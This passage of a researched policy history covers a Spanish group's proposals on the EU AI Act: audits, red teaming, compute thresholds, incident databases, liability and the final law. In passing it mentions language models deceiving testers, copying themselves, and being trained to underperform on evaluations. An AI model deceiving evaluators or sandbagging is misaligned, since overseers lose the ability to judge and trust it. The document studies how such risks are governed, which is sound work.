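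It was unclear who could do the external audits. The group suggested the consultancies Deloitte and PwC, which had experience auditing algorithms, and non-profit organisations such as the Eticas Foundation, but acknowledged that training specialists would take significant effort. Checking a lending algorithm for bias is very different from finding out whether a language model can deceive its testers. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, thought it would be a problem if only a few organisations did these assessments, and wanted several to look for flaws independently.

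The group's best reply is that it limited compulsory external audits to frontier models, of which it counted only one. Its payment arrangements are less convincing. It wanted outside auditors because companies have a conflict of interest when they assess themselves, but auditors paid by those companies have one too. The group did not explain who would choose the auditor.

In red teaming, specialists use an attacker's methods to find weaknesses. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales wanted exercises to look for harmful uses of a model, weak points in essential infrastructure, and ways structural harms could develop. In the Spanish version, it proposed that INCIBE create a network of paid experts to look for misuse and that the Joint Cyberspace Command lead the exercises on infrastructure. The experts would have to pass a psychological test and sign a strict confidentiality agreement. The European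 Central Bank had already introduced a similar framework for the financial sector in 2018.

The draft Act required providers to identify "known and foreseeable risks" and reduce them until the remaining risk was acceptable. It did not define these terms, so a careless company could plead ignorance. The group favoured a stricter reading, in which a company is responsible for what it would have known after a reasonable effort. AESIA would use the sandbox to work out how much effort is reasonable, with help from red teaming and a safety engineering method that examines how each part of a system could fail. The group did not settle how much remaining risk is acceptable, which is probably the hardest judgment for a regulator.

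Companies have a reason to hide their failures, so other developers cannot learn from them. AESIA would collect the serious incidents that the Act already required providers to report, remove the names, and have specialists look for patterns. A second database would hold risks that had not yet caused harm. Public annual reports would contain the lessons. Anonymity should make companies more willing to report, but it would also prevent customers from learning which products had failed. The definition of a serious incident was also narrow. It covered harm to people's physical safety, property, the environment and critical infrastructure, so a biased hiring system might never be recorded.

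Under the Commission's draft, a company that substantially modified an AI system would replace the original developer as its legal provider. The group wanted the original developer to remain liable if someone changed the system's purpose or used it in a way that posed an unacceptable risk, even if that use violated the instructions. The developer would also be liable for copies that escaped because of poor security. This would give developers a strong reason to protect their models and monitor their use. It could also make them pay for misuse they could not realistically prevent, especially if they had released a model for anyone to download.

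The draft let authorities remove a dangerous system from the market but did not explain how. The report proposed that SEDIA write a plan modelled on the one for telecommunications equipment, with market studies, inspections and temporary suspensions. Providers would have to analyse their systems' logs and reserve the right to cut off customers. The telecommunications plan is an imperfect model. It describes the difficulty of tracing products bought online from abroad, and software is even easier to copy and move.

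A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Act's original draft regulated AI mainly by its use, so it suited such models poorly. The group wanted the Act to cover them explicitly and apply all of its proposed obligations to them. The other measures for frontier models depend heavily on this one, since a register or an audit requirement is of little use if the law does not cover the model.

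The group asked for guidelines on applying international humanitarian law to military AI, which the Act excluded. It also wanted Spain and the EU to keep pressing for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and on the automation of nuclear command. These are among the gravest dangers in the report, but the proposal is the least developed of the nine, with no responsible body, timetable or means of enforcement.

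### An imagined model, from training to withdrawal

For example, a company might plan to train a large language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sell access to it in Spain.

1. The company tells AESIA about the project before training starts. Auditors test early versions on the company's own machines and find no sign that the model can copy itself.
2. A chemist in the red-teaming network gets the model to explain how to make a toxic substance. The company changes its training data, repeats the tests, and records the problem in the risk database without its name.
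3. The company registers the model three months before release. AESIA reviews the audit, and sales begin.
4. A small firm adapts the model to help hospitals decide which emergency patients to treat first. The original company had not intended this use, but it remains liable along with the firm.
5. The system wrongly classes a patient as a minor case, and the patient suffers serious harm. The firm reports the incident, and inspectors find the same fault at other hospitals.
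6. Neither company can correct the fault, so the authorities order a withdrawal. The original company cuts off the firm's access, and the hospitals return to their earlier procedure.

The last step works because the model runs on the company's servers. If someone had stolen a copy, the company might have to pay for the damage, but neither it nor AESIA could switch that copy off.

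## How the work was received and what followed

The AI report attracted little visible attention when it came out. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales announced it on 15 June 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, an English-language site for people who want to do the most good with limited resources. In Bas's archive of forum posts, the announcement has 22 points, a score based on readers' votes, and no comments. The group's April article on the Spanish sandbox has 55 points and two comments, and its report on food security in Argentina has 66 points and three comments. Tinoco, JorgeTorresC and Bas (2023) invited readers to an online presentation on 23 June. Three people said on the forum that they would attend, but others could register through a separate link, so the audience may have been larger.

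Forum scores are a poor measure of a report meant for Spanish regulators, who had little reason to read the site. A reply from a ministry, a newspaper article about the report or a citation in an official document would be better evidence, but none has been found. The closest is the foreword by García del Blanco, who was also one of the interviewees. ORCG listed AESIA among the bodies it dealt with in 2024 but did not say what they discussed. It also listed that year's press coverage, including an opinion article in *El País* and an interview in the Colombian newspaper *El Tiempo*, but this coverage was about global catastrophic risks in general or Latin America.

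### Proposals for the EU negotiators

By autumn 2023 the group was working on the text of the AI Act. Bas (2023) made six recommendations to the negotiators in *RCG Position Paper* and supplied wording they could copy into the law. Four concerned frontier models. The Act would define these models by training compute, require independent experts to test them, require developers to manage risks throughout a model's life, and require developers to keep control of their models after release.

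Bas also wanted an EU AI Office with its own legal personality, which would set the thresholds and coordinate testing. He argued that the same rules should apply to frontier models released for anyone to download, because a developer can do little about misuse once copies are public. Less powerful open models could be exempt, since outside researchers use them to find flaws and study safety.

The separate category for frontier models had a political purpose. Several companies and officials feared that strict rules for every foundation model would overburden small developers. The strictest rules could be made even stricter if they applied to only a handful of companies.

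The group had also changed its proposed threshold, from 10²⁵ operations in June to the 10²⁴ that Bas now suggested. His research note from the same negotiations, *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, listed nine models above the lower figure. Bas favoured caution because users can make a model more capable after release with better prompts, extra training data or access to other software.

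The note describes two ways to estimate training compute. A developer can multiply the operations in each pass through the network by the number of passes. An outsider who does not know the network's design can multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use, usually 30% to 40%. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, running at 35% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The resulting model would face the strictest rules under the October threshold but not under the June one.

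Bas proposed that the law give a general definition of a "very capable foundation model" instead of either number, and leave the thresholds to the European Commission, which could change them as algorithms improved. He advised against adding performance tests for now because scores are hard to standardise and developers could train a model to do badly on purpose.

The group's academic paper, *The EU AI Act* (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024), examined the European Parliament's draft of May 2023 and found its duties for foundation models generally adequate but vague. For instance, the draft listed testing by independent experts only as one possible method, so a developer could have treated it as optional. The draft was weakest on what happens after release, when it required little more of developers than instructions for companies that build on the model. The paper was still awaiting publication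 when the negotiators reached their agreement in December 2023, so it probably had little effect on them.

Other organisations in Spain were lobbying on the same law with different priorities. A group of Spanish organisations, including the Eticas Foundation and the transparency group CIVIO, drafted Statewatch's *Open letter to the Spanish Presidency of the Council* (2023), whose 61 signatories asked for stronger protection of fundamental rights. IA Ciudadana (2023) called for public participation in AI oversight and objected to letting large companies decide how risky their own systems are. It shared the Observatorio's distrust of self-assessment, but based its case on democratic rights rather than catastrophes.

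In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models. Researchers, think tanks and civil society groups responded with an open letter supporting the Spanish presidency's approach. The summary *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023) describes this approach as focused on developers' responsibilities. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* (2023) confirms that the institute signed. ORCG would have been a natural signatory, but its signature is unconfirmed, and neither its review of 2023 nor its later account of its work on the Act mentions the letter.

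### The nine recommendations and the final law

The Council adopted the Act on 21 May 2024, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a study of the final text. The law uses the term "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on providers of those with "systemic risk", which are roughly the models the group called "frontier models".

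| Recommendation of June 2023 | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detect frontier models by training compute | Article 51 presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; Article 52 makes the developer notify the Commission within two weeks | Mostly adopted |
| Strengthen internal and external audits | Article 55 requires model evaluations but does not reserve them for outsiders; Article 43 keeps internal checks for most high-risk systems | Adopted in part |
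| Simulate attacks and other scenarios | Article 55 requires adversarial testing by developers; no public network of experts | Adopted in part |
| Clarify duties of risk management | Article 9 covers "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks but does not define the effort required | Adopted in part |
| Collect incidents and risks in databases | Articles 55 and 73 require reports of serious incidents; no shared database of anonymous cases or of risks | Adopted in part |
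| Keep original providers responsible | Under Article 25, whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system replaces the original provider, who must still cooperate | Mostly left out |
| Plan how to withdraw harmful systems | Articles 79 and 93 give authorities powers to order a withdrawal; no detailed plan | Adopted in part |
| Include foundation models in the Act | Articles 51 to 56 cover general-purpose models | Adopted |
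| Set norms for military AI | Article 2 excludes military uses | Left out |

The final law's rules on incidents are better than those in the draft that the group had criticised. The definition of a serious incident now includes breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory hiring system could qualify. The final law does not reflect the group's position on liability. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, the original developer can still hand over most of its legal duties to that company, although it has to share information and provide technical help.

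Spain's Royal Decree 817/2023, of 8 November 2023, set the rules for the sandbox before the negotiations ended. Alongside high-risk systems, it admitted foundation models and general-purpose systems, which on paper addressed Lorente's concern that the trial might ignore them. Participants had to set up a risk management system, assess their own compliance and report serious incidents. The decree did not set a compute threshold or require outside audits, and it excluded military systems. The sandbox therefore tested the Act's basic duties but few of the group's proposed additions.

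### Agreement or influence

In its *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, from early 2024, ORCG said it was pleased to have "contributed with information" to a formula based on criteria such as training compute. It supported this modest claim only with links to its own papers, and no negotiator or official is known to have confirmed it.

The group proposed its threshold in June and the Spanish presidency put forward a similar idea in October, so some influence is possible. Hub France IA's *Statement GPAI AI Act* (2024) describes the presidency's plan for the negotiating session of 24 October. Under this plan, all foundation models would be subject to transparency requirements, very capable ones would be subject to further requirements based on computing power, and a third category would cover systems with many users. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI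 Foundation Models* (2023) reports that on 7 November the presidency proposed that the Commission alone should enforce certain requirements for these models and that the most powerful ones should undergo adversarial testing.

But the idea had several other sources. In his research note, Bas credited two earlier proposals for separate tiers, one of them by Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament. The Parliament's draft already mentioned large training runs and evaluation by independent experts. The United States had just introduced reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

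The threshold is evidence against a strong influence by the group. Although the final Act has the same number as the June report, the papers that the group wrote for the negotiators recommended a number ten times lower and advised against fixing any number in the law. The AI Office is also part of the Commission rather than the independent body Bas had asked for. The law does apply its strictest duties to open models with systemic risk, as he wanted, but he noted that the Council's and Parliament's drafts already covered open models.

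The Commission can change the threshold to reflect technical progress, but the text of Article 51 has stayed the same since its adoption. The June report warned that better algorithms could let dangerous models fall below the threshold, while Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* says that it may eventually capture every new large model. Both could happen, and either would make a fixed threshold a worse guide to which models need the most attention.

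After the Act passed, ORCG joined several working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with support from the funder Longview Philanthropy. The code is voluntary and explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Nearly a thousand people took part in the drafting, so the effect of one small group is very hard to trace. The final version, from July 2025, calls for developers of the most powerful models to use independent external evaluators in many cases. This provision is closer to ORCG's position on audits than the Act is.

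### The sandbox, the agency and the timetable in 2026

The Spanish trial ended on 12 June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, reports that the programme received 44 applications and that 11 systems completed it. Participants received training on their legal duties, analysed and adapted their systems, and then checked whether the systems complied with them. The main products are technical guides for high-risk systems, which AESIA has published. The ministry does not mention ORCG or any test of a frontier model.

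The trial finished two years after the Act became law, too late to affect its text. It may still affect how companies comply, because most of the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026, but in May the Parliament and the Council agreed, as part of a package called the AI Omnibus, to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, which many experts and organisations signed before those negotiations, objected that the Commission's proposal went far beyond the technical changes it had promised. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

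AESIA began work in 2024. It plans to distribute the guides and open new calls for sandboxes under an AI bill that the Spanish government approved on 26 May 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft Organic Law on the Good Use and Governance of AI* (2026) summarises the version that Congress issued in June, which covers supervision, sandboxes, state use of AI, and penalties.

### From Spain to Latin America

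While the EU negotiations continued, the rest of the team worked mostly on Latin America. It published the report on food security in Argentina with ALLFED in April 2023 and the one on emerging infectious diseases in Guatemala that September. The report on Latin America as a whole followed at the turn of the year. In its summary, ORCG covers AI, biological risks and an abrupt loss of sunlight, and concludes that some countries in the region had taken steps to manage global catastrophic risks, but that these were still limited.

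The work in Argentina came closest to changing an official plan. JorgeTorresC and colleagues report that the group supported the drafting of the country's disaster reduction plan for 2024 to 2030 and wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes. The plan's technical commission on information and risk scenarios included the chapter in its working manual, though the group's account is the only evidence for this. The manual is an internal government document, and the chapter does not oblige anyone to stockpile food or prepare greenhouses. The group reported no result as specific for Spain in its reviews of 2023 and 2024.

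A related academic paper models Argentina during a nuclear winter. According to ORCG's summary, the country would face famine if it did nothing, but could feed itself and export a significant amount of food to its neighbours if it adapted in time. The group turned the same idea into a tabletop exercise in which participants rehearse their decisions.

In 2024 the team also surveyed professionals in nine Latin American countries about biosafety. Respondents prioritized training and stronger regulation, and complained of too little money and government support. A new edition of the regional report had a prologue by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, and brought the group more press coverage than its work on Spain had.

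The group's work on AI continued to focus on Europe. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) studied EuroHPC, the partnership that pools Europe's public supercomputers. The 2023 report had proposed restricting access to these machines for teams that managed risks badly. *Compute for Good* recommended using them for beneficial applications, safety research and tests of AI models, and to pilot a European research centre modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory.

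ORCG also designed the AI Risk Explorer and obtained money for it from the foundation Open Philanthropy. RiesgosIA.org, a Spanish-language site with a similar name and a more educational purpose, opened in February 2026. ohsem.me's *New Periodic Table of AI Risks Organizes 118 Artificial Intelligence Threats* (2026) describes the site, which maps 118 types of risk, links to a database of more than 1,300 documented risks, and offers a career guide and a job board. In Madrid, the Elcano Royal Institute studies the misuse of AI from the perspective of foreign policy. Its *Risk without borders* argues that other countries will copy the EU's rules only if the rules are good. ORCG's hopes for the "Brussels effect" depend on the same condition.

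### Money and the group's status

At the end of 2024, ORCG said that grants would fund its AI work through 2025 but that a lack of money threatened its other programmes. In an emergency appeal on 30 April 2025, it asked for at least 55,000 dollars within a month. It wanted to find out whether donors cared enough about the other projects to justify continuing them.

| Project | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|
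| Help Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica apply an OECD framework on emerging critical risks | 60,000 to 250,000 |
| Persuade Brazil to include extreme food catastrophes in its national risk plan | 50,000 to 85,000 |
| Hold a workshop on biosecurity in Mexico and prepare free training materials | 38,000 to 78,000 |

The three projects would have cost at least 148,000 dollars together, so the minimum target could have paid for either the Brazilian or the Mexican project at its lowest cost, but not both. The OECD project, the most relevant to Spain, would have brought officials together for foresight workshops and simulation exercises on dangers such as new pandemics and advanced AI. It still depended on an emergency appeal in 2025, four years after the founders had wanted something similar from Spanish civil protection.

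The appeal received 69 points and no comments on the forum, and there is no public record of how much it raised. In May 2026, Bas's forum profile still listed him as AI policy lead at ORCG, but the appeal was the last post listed there. The organisation may well have continued its funded work on AI, but the profile is weak evidence that it was still active, since Bas may not have updated it.
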